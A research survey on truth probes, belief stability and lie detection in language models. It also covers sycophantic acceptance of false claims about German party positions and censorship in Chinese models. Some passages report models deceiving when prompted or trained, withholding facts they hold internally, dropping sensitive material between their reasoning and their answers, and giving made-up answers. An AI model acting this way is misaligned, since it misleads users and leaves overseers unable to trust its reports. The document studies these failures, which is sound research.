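A third reply is that representing truth helps a model predict text, because true statements tend to appear together. Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model memorised individual facts within a few steps and only later learned to separate true from false. This explanation is less reassuring for charged facts. Text that rejects one claim of climate science tends to reject others, so a model could improve its predictions by representing which community a text comes from. This last point is an inference, because the toy model contained no competing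 communities.

### A third category

A two-way probe has to place every statement on a line between true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose three categories, based on how much support a model's stored information K gives to a statement φ:

- true, if P(φ | K) reaches a threshold
- false, if P(not φ | K) reaches a threshold
- neither, if both fall short

They tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, drugs and word meanings. To create statements without a settled answer, they invented names that occur neither in the real world nor in fiction, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia".

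Their method trains a probe to distinguish each category from the other two, then combines the three results with a softmax. The probes use activations from the whole statement because the last token may not carry all the information. *Conformal prediction* then uses held-out labelled statements to produce a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. The result is confident if the set contains only "true" and uncertain if it contains both "true" and "neither". The chosen rate is guaranteed only for new statements that resemble the held-out ones, so calibration on drug facts would not cover claims about immigration.

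The two-way probes often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, even after Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave them a way to abstain. The three-way probe did better on the topic it was trained on and generalized better to other topics. The "true" and "false" directions were not exact opposites, so a low score for "true" isn't necessarily evidence that the model represents the claim as false.

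A two-way truth probe might give the same score to two claims that are uncertain for different reasons, which could matter a good deal for hedging. Suppose a three-way probe gives two claims the same score of 0.55 for "true". One scores 0.05 for "false" and 0.40 for "neither", and the other scores 0.40 for "false" and 0.05 for "neither". The first pattern suggests missing information, and the second suggests conflicting information.

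### How far the boundary moves

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested how much the result depends on which statements researchers count as true. They used the same 16 models and three topics, and added statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Their baseline probe separated true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one group of "neither" statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many of the statements originally labelled true it no longer classified as true.

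| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Drugs | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statements | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Fictional statements | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Random activations | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

The percentages are shares of all the true test statements. On word meanings, the baseline probe classified only about 70 percent of them as true, and after the invented statements were relabelled, it no longer classified almost half of those as true. Invented statements also had the largest effect when the researchers put 100 relabelled statements into the prompt instead of using a probe. With invented statements in the prompt, models stopped labelling 36.3 percent of the true city statements as true, compared with 26.1 percent with fictional statements.

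The boundary therefore depends partly on the researcher's choices. It moved most on word meanings, where the test items included unusual words such as "hoagy". Models have seen a lot of text about climate and vaccines, so the smaller shifts for cities may be the better guide to those topics. But Dies and colleagues say they didn't test disputed claims.

### How well a belief survives alongside others

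Two claims with the same score can differ in how easily the model abandons them. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that supports "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. They define the stability of a believed statement P as

γ(P) = share of the other statements x that the model does not disbelieve for which Pr(P | x) > t

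Pr(P | x) is estimated by applying a three-way probe to the sentence "Given x, P", after training the probe on sentences of that form. The threshold t is the lowest "true" probability among the statements that the probe classifies as true. With three categories, t can be as low as one-third.

Suppose the threshold is 0.50, and the warming claim and the claim that the Moon is the main cause of ocean tides both have a "true" probability of 0.90. Of 200 other statements, 196 leave the tides claim above the threshold, for a stability of 0.98, and 130 leave the warming claim above it, for a stability of 0.65. The model supports both claims strongly, but its support for the warming claim is more fragile.

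Across 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, typical stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for word meanings. A statement's probability explained a little under half of the variation. To test whether stability predicted behaviour, the researchers paired statements with similar probabilities and had a simulated user challenge the model's judgement three times. On average, the model's confidence moved more for the less stable statement in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic. The effects were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026 in probability. The confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations.

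The values also changed considerably with the method of estimating conditional probabilities, so they are more useful for ranking claims than as absolute figures. The researchers describe the probe's probabilities as estimates of support rather than direct observations of credence. Even so, stability might help explain some hedges. A model could assign the warming claim a high probability, but a much lower one when the conversation also mentions that the climate has changed naturally before. Its hedging would then reflect fragile confidence rather than steady doubt or evasion.

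All three studies use "neither" statements that differ from disputed political facts:

| Kind of statement | Example | What the training text probably contains | Tested in these studies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Staakess is in Marbate | Nothing | In all three |
| Fictional | Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific | A consistent story | Only in the relabelling test |
| Unsettled by evidence | A $15 minimum wage raises unemployment | Arguments on both sides | No |
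| Settled but politically disputed | Human activity is the main cause of warming | Arguments on both sides, with the evidence on one | No |

A probe that detects the first kind may have learned to detect unfamiliar names, which does not help distinguish the last two kinds.

### Transfer between kinds of truth

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on another. They wrote true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical behaviour. They scored each probe by the share of true-false pairs it ranked correctly, where 0.5 is chance. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind scored above 0.95 on that kind and also worked well on the other four.

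The same probes largely failed on two kinds of lying, scoring about 0.55. The first was sycophancy, where the model answered a science question on its own, then got the same question from a user who claimed relevant expertise and suggested an answer. The researchers looked at cases where the model changed its answer. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against what the user expected. A probe trained on the second kind scored only 0.28 on the ordinary statements, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones.

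A probe trained on all the kinds of truth together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that some directions in a model work across many kinds of truth and others work for only one. The general directions may be less useful for showing what drives a model's answers. When the researchers shifted Llama 3.1 8B along a general direction, its preference for correct answers to factual questions fell slightly, while shifting it along most of the specialised directions raised that preference.

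The probes' failure on sycophancy suggests they may also fail on charged facts, since a hedge may also depend on what the user is likely to accept. Instruction tuning seems to make the problem worse. Probes trained on factual and other ordinary statements scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the tuned versions.

### Transfer between wordings

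Haller and colleagues tested whether true and false statements stay separable when the wording changes. They added typos, changed the punctuation and word order, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They trained a new probe on each altered version, so a worse result meant the activations had become harder to separate, not that an old probe had failed to transfer.

On simple statements in their original form, all three methods scored at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. Scores fell as the text became less probable to the model, across model families and on every dataset. Translation lowered scores even though it didn't make the text less probable. Scores on questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary exam format fell about as quickly as scores on the full set. Scores held up well on sociology but fell sharply on high school world history.

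Political sides often use different words for the same issue. If a probe gives 0.90 to "Human activity is the main cause of warming since 1950" and 0.60 to a version in the words of a sceptical newspaper column, the difference may come from the wording. Wording could also explain a difference in scores between two claims from opposite political sides.

### Truth and the expected answer

When a model answers honestly, the true answer and the answer the situation calls for are the same. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) shows how this can mislead a researcher. In the experiment, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

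In conversations with allies, the true bit and the expected answer are identical, so a probe trained only on those conversations receives the same labels whether the researcher means to detect truth or the expected answer. Jayabahu calls this agreement in the training data *perfect aliasing*. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposite, so if the probe's ranking score for truth is 0.10, its score for the expected answer must be 0.90.

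He trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave rivals a false answer every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally conversations had an average score of 0.006 for truth on rival conversations, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit was therefore still recoverable, although the first result alone could suggest that the model had learned to hide or discard it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the two labels.

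A researcher can't tell which kind of probe they have from good performance in honest settings. For one version of the prompt, Jayabahu applied two probes to Llama 3.1 8B, and both were perfect on ally conversations. On rival conversations, the probe trained on that version scored 0.080 for truth, while the probe trained on another version scored 0.986. An important limit of the experiment is that the prompt stated the bit, so the probes may have read a retained copy of it, whereas a model has to recall a fact about vaccines from training.

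City statements are like the conversations with allies, since the true answer is also the one users expect from a helpful assistant. On charged facts, a developer's preference for balance can make "views differ" the expected answer even when the true answer is "yes". A probe trained on city statements might track either the true answer or the expected one. Because "views differ" isn't the opposite of "yes", I expect a probe that tracks the expected answer to give scores nearer the middle rather than reverse its ranking of true and false statements. A middling score for the warming claim could then reflect low internal confidence, a weak probe or a learned habit of balance.

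How well lie detectors work also depends on whether the behaviour comes from a prompt or from training. Cooney (2026) evaluated four detectors in *Did you lie?*. Across 31 models prompted to lie, all four did better on more capable models. The detectors that used activations or token probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Hedging on political topics probably comes mostly from training, so the second result is more relevant here. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

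### Checks for a charged claim

Before a probe's score on a charged claim can count as credence, the probe should pass a test on true and false claims favoured by each political side. Here are four examples, with a rough sorting by side:

| Claim | True? | Favoured by | Truth probe | Probe for left-favoured claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human activity is the main cause of warming since 1950 | Yes | Left | High | High |
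| Natural cycles are the main cause of warming since 1950 | No | Right | Low | Low |
| Nuclear power causes fewer deaths per unit of electricity than coal | Yes | Right | High | Low |
| Nuclear power causes more deaths per unit of electricity than coal | No | Left | Low | High |

A researcher who tested only the two warming claims couldn't tell the probes apart, for the same reason that ally conversations couldn't separate truth from the expected answer. Testing the nuclear claims as well distinguishes them. With many claims in each group, a truth probe should rank true claims above false ones within each side and give true claims from both sides similar average scores. This check matters because truth and political leaning may overlap in a model's activations, as a later section discusses.

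*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used a similar design for historical figures. It compared false claims that a person such as Darwin would have believed with false claims on the same topics that he would have rejected. Scores were scaled so that known false statements averaged 0 and known true ones averaged 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B to play a historical figure raised the score of the false claims that figure would have believed by only 0.05, although the model played the role convincingly. Putting politically charged claims on the same scale would show how they compare with ordinary true and false statements, without treating the score as a probability.

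Several other checks follow from the problems above:

- **Calibration on charged claims.** Of the settled charged claims that score around 0.90, about 90 percent should be true. This takes many claims. If 45 of 50 were true, the 95 percent confidence interval would still run from about 0.78 to 0.97.
- **Rewording.** The score should hold up in each side's vocabulary and in translation.
- **Changed expectations.** Researchers should train the probe on labelled claims under instructions to answer plainly, to stay neutral and to argue the false side, then keep it fixed. If the score for a new claim changes a lot with the instruction alone, the probe is partly measuring the instruction.
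- **Unsettled questions.** Claims such as the one about the minimum wage should score differently from settled claims that are merely controversial.

A score that passed these tests would be a much better estimate of credence, though the imaginary model with credences of 0.7 and 0.3 would still pass most of them. Comparing the score with the model's probabilities and decisions on the same claims could expose that kind of error. A later section covers research that applies probes to facts that Chinese models censor.

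Even a good probe is useful only if researchers score the right sentence. Anthropic notes that a lie detector scores only assertions, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. If a model writes "Climate scientists are divided over the main cause", researchers can score that sentence as well as the claim about warming. A low score for the first and a high score for the second would be evidence from the model's activations against its hedge. If it writes "People hold a range of views on this", the sentence is true, so a high score would not indicate whether the model was being evasive.

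## Questions about German party positions

Most of the experiments so far used neutral facts, but Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, used political ones. They asked models directly where German parties stand, then asked questions that assumed the opposite of a party's actual position, and counted how often the models corrected the false assumption. They estimated what a model knows from how reliably it answers the direct question, a form of sampling consistency, and didn't measure token probabilities or activations.

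The facts come from the Wahl-O-Mat, a voting guide published by Germany's Federal Agency for Political Education. Parties say whether they agree with a list of claims, so the correct answers are on record, and voters compare the parties' answers with their own. The edition for the 2024 European election had 38 claims, including that Germany should replace the euro with a national currency. Lachenmaier and colleagues used the answers of four parties: Die Linke (left), the SPD (centre-left), the CDU/CSU (centre-right) and the AfD (far right).

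Facts about party positions are less contentious than the causes of global warming. The AfD's supporters and opponents disagree about border controls, but they can agree that the party wants them. The study therefore shows how models handle facts about politics, but only indirectly how they handle facts that political camps dispute.

### Direct and loaded questions

A *direct question* asks whether a party holds a position, such as whether the AfD really supports permanent border controls inside the EU. The correct answer is yes. Each fact also has a version with "not in favour", whose correct answer is no.

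A *loaded question* takes a claim for granted while asking about something else. One example is whether voters resented the fact that the AfD is *not* in favour of permanent border controls. Answering "yes" or "no" leaves this false claim uncorrected, so a good reply has to challenge it. Llama 3 instead replied that there were signs many voters were angry about the AfD's opposition to the controls.

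The researchers built 882 loaded questions by combining 147 pairs of a party and a claim with six verbs: find out, discover, notice, realise, regret and resent. They put each question to GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B three times, in German. Seven annotators, including the researchers, sorted the replies to loaded questions into three outcomes, with high agreement (a kappa of 0.82):

- **Rejected.** The reply disputes the false assumption or gives the party's real position. Replies in which the model said it lacked the knowledge to answer also count.
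- **Accepted.** The reply treats the assumption as true, for example by estimating how many voters noticed it.
- **Imprecise.** The reply is off topic, or doesn't make clear whether it accepts the assumption.

### Belief groups

Each fact has six direct answers, three to each version of the question. Lachenmaier and colleagues sorted the facts into four *belief groups* by the number of correct answers: false belief (0 or 1 correct), no or weak belief (2 or 3), moderate belief (4 or 5) and strong correct belief (all 6).

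Using both versions prevents a model that tends to agree from appearing knowledgeable. A model that always answers yes gets three of the six answers right, which puts it in the weak group. A model that guesses at random has only a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right.

However, the groups don't distinguish ignorance from hedging. When the researchers asked whether the SPD favours growing more genetically modified crops, GPT-4o replied that the party's position could vary and that views within it differ. This reply resembles "experts disagree", and it doesn't count as correct because the researchers required the model to confirm or deny the claim. A model that strongly favoured the right answer internally but hedged on every question about a party would be in a low belief group. So while six correct answers are good evidence that a model has the answer available, a lower score is only weak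 evidence that it doesn't.

### How often the models corrected the assumption

| Model | Direct answers correct | Loaded: accepted | Loaded: imprecise | Loaded: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4% | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 61.6% | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% |

Llama answered direct questions about as well as a coin toss would, so many of its failures may be due to ignorance. GPT-4o knew much more, and its results depended heavily on the belief group. (The paper's appendix appears to swap the two middle groups. The figures here follow its main text and its results for individual parties.)

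| GPT-4o's belief group | Accepted in all three samples | Rejected in all three samples |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 85% | 0% |
| No or weak belief | 41% | 6% |
| Moderate belief | 31% | 9% |
| Strong correct belief | 8% | 53% |

Even after six correct direct answers, GPT-4o accepted the falsehood or answered imprecisely in at least one of three samples for 47 percent of the loaded questions. The failure rate for individual replies was lower, since one imprecise answer in three was enough for a question to count. Lachenmaier and colleagues gave each reply 2 points for a rejection, 1 for an imprecise answer and 0 for an acceptance, and published the totals over the three samples. A total of 4 could mean two rejections and an acceptance, or one rejection and two imprecise answers, so the exact rates can only be narrowed to a range. GPT-4o accepted the falsehood at least once for between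 22 and 40 percent of these questions, and between 30 and 39 percent of its individual replies failed to reject it.

Mistral did worse, accepting the falsehood in all three samples for a third of the questions in its strong group, about the same share as in its weaker groups. Mistral's knowledge of the answer seems to have made little difference to how it responded to a loaded question.

### Whether the party mattered

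GPT-4o rejected 60.5 percent of false assumptions about the AfD, but about 26 percent of those about the SPD or the CDU/CSU. Most of this difference disappears among facts for which all six direct answers were correct. The shares in the middle column are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Party | Rejected, all loaded questions | Share of questions in the strong group | Rejected in all three samples, strong group only |
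|---|---|---|---|
| AfD | 60.5% | about 70% | 57% |
| Die Linke | 39.9% | about 50% | 52% |
| SPD | 26.0% | about 30% | 50% |
| CDU/CSU | 26.1% | about 25% | 46% |

GPT-4o answered direct questions about the AfD much more reliably, which explains much of why it corrected more mistakes about the party. The remaining 11-point gap between the AfD and the CDU/CSU could easily be due to chance, since the strong group appears to contain only 54 questions about the CDU/CSU, built from nine facts.

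Lachenmaier and colleagues put more weight on the weak group. In that group, GPT-4o rejected the falsehood in all three samples for 25 percent of AfD questions, compared with 0 to 8 percent for the other parties. They suggest that the model challenges claims about the AfD even when it lacks the relevant knowledge, perhaps because people do the same with controversial parties. Judging by the percentages, however, the 25 percent is six out of 24 questions, built from only four facts.

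### Face-saving

Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that a model that goes along with a false claim about a party's position, despite having learned the actual position, is imitating *face-saving*. People tend to avoid open contradiction because it threatens the other person's self-image, or "face", and a model trained on human text could learn to do the same.

The evidence comes from the direct questions. GPT-4o was right 89.5 percent of the time when the correct answer was yes and 63.6 percent when it was no. For Mistral, the figures were 80.1 and 43.1 percent, while Llama showed almost no difference (52.7 and 50.2 percent).

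This is good evidence of a bias towards "yes", but weak evidence of face-saving. Someone who asks whether it is true that the AfD opposes border controls hasn't claimed that it does, so answering "no" wouldn't contradict them. A habit of agreeing with any statement in the prompt would produce the same figures, and Röttger and colleagues' multiple-choice results already suggested such a habit in GPT-3.5. However, a bias towards "yes" is a poor explanation for failures in the strong group, where the model had correctly answered "no" three times out of three.

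### Simpler explanations

The model may not check the assumption. A loaded question asks about voters and mentions the party's position only in a subordinate clause, so even a model with no tendency to be polite could answer the part about voters without comparing the clause with what it learned in training.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested a related idea by presenting 300 false claims on many subjects, first alone and then inside a routine work request. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3 percent of the claims when they appeared alone and 10 percent when they were inside a request, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 99 to 68.3 percent. These drops probably overstate what happens in ordinary use, because the requests discouraged unsolicited comments and the researchers tried up to ten versions per claim. Still, they show that a model can leave an error uncorrected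 because it is carrying out a task.

Chen and colleagues also examined one open model, Qwen3.5-9B. Its activations at the false claim were nearly identical in the two settings, and it assigned the words similar probabilities. These measurements don't quite establish their conclusion that the model recognizes the error in both settings and withholds the correction, because identical text should produce similar activations whether or not the model represents it as false. A truth probe would have been a more direct test. Their steering experiment is more persuasive. Adding a "correction" direction to the activations raised the correction rate from 0 to 58.2 percent without giving the model any new information, though steering towards correction could also make a model dispute true claims.

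A model could also treat the assumption as new information. Parties change their positions, and GPT-4o came out a month before the election in question. If a user writes as though everyone knows that the AfD opposes border controls, a model with low confidence about the party's position has some reason to accept the claim. If this explanation is right, acceptance should fall steadily as knowledge improves, as it does in GPT-4o's results.

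Newer models readily accept claims about parties in documents they are given. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash short passages on party positions from the Wahl-O-Mat for Germany's 2025 federal election. In one test, they replaced a party's position with that of an ideologically distant party. On average, the models' scores for faithful, impartial and suitably confident reporting stayed within a point of the normal 97 percent, so they mostly reported the substituted position as the party's own, which was the correct behaviour in that experiment. An assumption inside a question is weaker evidence than a document, but a model trained to rely on supplied text may not distinguish the two as a linguist would.

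### Telling the explanations apart

Varying the source of a false claim can help separate politeness from trust in the source. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, in five languages, including German, on false statements adapted from exam questions. The models pushed back less when a student or professor asked for reading on a false statement than when the prompt asked whether the statement was true, and less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than to a friend. Contradicting a textbook is hardly more embarrassing for the user than contradicting a friend, so the second difference fits trust in the source better than politeness. Politeness could still affect the wording. Of all the replies to these requests, 29.4 percent mixed pushback with affirmation, and in a study with 300 people, such ambiguous corrections sometimes failed to correct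 the reader's belief.

The written steps of reasoning models are another source of evidence. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, used about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, and found that reasoning models failed to challenge 26 to 42 percent of the false ones. They read the reasoning behind 240 failures from two open models. In 57 percent, the model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning, which suggests that it had considered whether the claim was true. In 43 percent, it selected or misrepresented evidence in the claim's favour. The researchers think the models assume that users want agreement. But many of the requests asked for an article supporting the claim, so the models may equally have been following instructions.

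The same kind of failure appears in both of these experiments, though neither was about party politics, so politics is not necessary for it. Because the German study had no neutral questions, it can't show whether politics makes the failure worse.

In the German study, Lachenmaier and colleagues also collected replies to loaded questions whose assumptions are *true*, but left analyzing them for later work. These replies matter because, as Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) show in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, methods that made models catch more false assumptions also made them reject more true ones. When Gemini 3 Flash checked assumptions behind questions about cancer without outside evidence, it correctly rejected 93 percent of the false ones but accepted only 33 percent of the true ones. If GPT-4o also disputed half of the true assumptions about the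 AfD, its 60.5 percent rejection rate for false ones would mostly reflect a tendency to dispute assumptions about that party whether or not they are true.

After a model accepts the false assumption that the AfD opposes border controls, the researcher could ask directly, in the same conversation, whether the party opposes them. The model should say yes if it treated the assumption as new information, but return to the right answer if it had overlooked it. A polite model might do either, so it would also be worth attributing the claim to a third person, so that the model can correct it without contradicting the user. The distinction matters for judging evasion because a model that has been persuaded is no longer withholding an answer it favours.

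### Newer chatbots and political falsehoods

All three models in the German study date from 2024, and current chatbots probably do much better on questions like these. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested six popular chatbots with web access on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or actors aligned with them (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026). They asked a neutral question about each story and a loaded one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six rejected that premise, and on average the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

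That average combines neutral and loaded questions, so it doesn't show how much the loaded wording hurt performance. The chatbots could also search for answers, and NPR didn't test what the underlying models knew without searching. Some failed replies did raise the right doubts. Meta AI presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France as a magazine's reporting, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. NPR didn't count this as a debunking because its rules required the reply to challenge the premise at the start.

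## Censored facts in Chinese models

GPT-4o usually answered correctly when researchers asked it directly where a German party stood. Many Chinese models don't answer even direct questions plainly if the topic is sensitive in China. They refuse, change the subject or give a false answer, yet the same model will sometimes answer correctly when someone repeats the question. These Chinese models are the clearest known example of models that have learned political facts but don't state them.

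These are politically charged factual questions. For example, the Chinese government and its critics disagree about whether China has held large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, in internment camps.

### Refusals and wrong answers

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models released between 2023 and 2025. They drew the questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had individually blocked. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

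ChatGLM refused 10 percent of the questions asked in Chinese, Ernie Bot 32 percent, DeepSeek about 36 percent and BaiChuan 60 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent. Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed the key components of the correct one. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM did so about 8 percent of the time, so the Chinese and American models differed much less consistently in accuracy than in refusals.

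The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some disputed the question, as when a model replied that no official information described Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point. One reply about internet censorship, for example, mentioned only lawful management of the internet. The rest were made up, as when one model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

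An invention like that could come from ignorance, since decades of censorship have removed a good deal from the Chinese text that developers train on, as Pan and Xu point out. But refusal rates depended much less on whether the prompt was in Chinese or English than on the model's country of origin, and on 30 less sensitive topics the Chinese models behaved more like the American ones. Regulation is a likely cause. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and many providers must pass a security assessment before release. A version of ChatGLM that predates the rules refused least. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and can't establish the cause. A refusal rate also can't show whether a model knows the answer.

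### DeepSeek's reasoning and its final answers

Researchers can check whether a reasoning model includes information in its written steps but omits it from its answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1 in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles that Chinese censors have removed, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each one.

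Twelve topics produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72, about 11 percent, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none. Neither problem occurred on 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal. The omissions were most common on legal institutions, politics and history, and none occurred on technology or the environment.

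These word counts are reasonable evidence that the model drops sensitive subjects between its reasoning and its answer, but weak evidence that it knows the facts. Qiu and colleagues counted only words from their own prompt, so the reasoning could repeat them without containing any information. An answer could also discuss the subject in other words. To show that the model knows the facts, researchers would need a list of facts that a good answer should contain and a way to test whether the model learned them.

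### Ninety questions and their reference facts

For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Tibet, COVID and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned. Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 for false to 100 for correct. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using 10 to tune their methods and 90 for testing. A refusal scored 50, so the selection favoured questions that drew false answers over those the model always refused.

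They then produced the reference facts in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1-mini, which answers questions on these topics accurately, answered each question 20 times.
2. GPT-5.2 split the answers into single claims and kept the politically sensitive ones.
3. Another model compared the claims by meaning, and the researchers merged near-duplicates.
4. Gemini 3 Flash checked whether each claim was correct, and the researchers dropped any claim that appeared in fewer than 3 of the 20 answers.

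This left over 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. For a question about why police detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008, the list includes the facts that he helped draft Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms, and that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired the manifesto. Requiring repetition and checking with another company's model should remove most one-off inventions. An error common to American models could pass both checks, but this probably affects few facts about such well-documented events.

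Qwen3-32B and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, then answered each question ten times. For every fact, Gemini 3 Flash recorded whether each answer stated it, contradicted it or didn't mention it. A fact counted as revealed if more of a model's ten answers stated it than contradicted it.

| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in an average answer | 44.9% | 14.1% | 82.0% |
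| Answers that contradict at least one fact | 36.6% | 45.4% | 3.9% |
| Refusals | 6.4% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Facts revealed over ten answers | 68.8% | 26.5% | 97.8% |
| Facts contradicted over ten answers | 22.2% | 43.8% | 0.8% |
| Facts never mentioned | 9.0% | 29.8% | 1.4% |

GPT-4.1-mini's scores are high partly because the facts came from its own answers. They serve as a ceiling rather than as a fair comparison.

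### Evidence that the models kept the facts

Qwen3-32B stated 45 percent of the facts in an average answer but stated 69 percent at least once across ten answers, so it had learned many facts that it often left out. Sampling consistency would be a misleading measure of this knowledge. If a model contradicts a fact in seven answers and states it in three, the fact gets a consistency of at most 0.3, although the three correct answers are good evidence that the model has learned it.

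Stronger evidence comes from training the Qwen models further on honesty in general. The researchers used conversations in which an assistant answered a question, sometimes deceptively, and the user then asked whether the answer was honest. They trained the models only on the honest reply to that second question. The conversations covered subjects such as English exams and none of the censored topics.

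After this training, the smaller model stated 73.2 percent of the facts, up from 26.5 percent, and contradicted 20.2 percent, down from 43.8 percent. The larger model had less room to improve, and the share of facts it stated rose from 68.8 to 77.3 percent. The training data couldn't have taught either model the missing facts, so the models must have learned those facts earlier. They also couldn't have copied the facts from an American model, because the honest replies were written by Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model.

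The smaller model's gain seems unlikely to have come from the training making it more talkative, so that it hit more facts by chance. More guessing should also have produced more contradictions, but they fell by more than half. The fact that a Czechoslovak manifesto inspired Charter 08 would also be hard to guess. If the gain is genuine, the smaller model already contained nearly two-thirds of the facts that its original answers omitted.

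It is less clear that the training worked by making the models more honest. Training on ordinary instructions and answers, with no emphasis on honesty, also made them more truthful. The benefit disappeared when DeepSeek wrote the answers to the same instructions. Some of the effect may therefore come from weakening the censorship training, or from habits the models picked up from text by Western models, though in either case the facts had to be in the models already.

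Changing the context also recovered facts without further training. The most effective changes raised the larger Qwen model's score to about 86 percent and the smaller one's to about 61 percent. They also worked on three much larger Chinese models. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went from revealing 26 percent of the facts to as many as 92 percent. Instructing the smaller Qwen model to be complete and accurate doubled its refusals and left its score almost unchanged at 26.9 percent, even though it revealed many more of the facts in other contexts.

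Recovered facts show what information a model contains, but not necessarily which account it favours. A model can describe the plot of a novel without treating it as true, and it could describe foreign reports about Xinjiang the same way. To find out which account it favours, researchers need to have the model judge an answer.

### Models as judges of their own answers

Casademunt and colleagues sorted answers that the two Qwen models had given under normal conditions into truthful and untruthful. An answer was truthful if it scored above 50 out of 100 overall, stated more than half of the reference facts, and contradicted none of them. It was untruthful if it scored 50 or less and stated no more than half of the facts. They left out answers that met neither definition.

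In the first test, which I will call self-judgement, the model saw the question and its own answer, but the prompt attributed the answer to another model. The model then had to decide whether the answer was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. In the second test, confession, the researchers continued the conversation and asked the model whether its last response contained inaccurate or biased statements.

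The table also includes a probe, described below. Balanced accuracy averages the share of untruthful answers that a method flags and the share of truthful answers that it passes, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Model and method | Untruthful answers flagged | Truthful answers flagged (false alarms) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, self-judgement | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, confession | 77.6% | 27.0% | 75.3% |
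| Qwen3-32B, probe | 85.7% | 43.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, judged by GPT-4.1-mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, self-judgement | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, confession | 20.5% | 51.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, probe | 68.7% | 3.2% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, judged by GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 6.5% | 96.3% |

The larger model rejected about four-fifths of its own untruthful answers when they appeared to come from another model, and its balanced accuracy was only 5.5 points below that of an uncensored judge. This is the study's strongest evidence that the false answers were not the model's best estimate of the truth.

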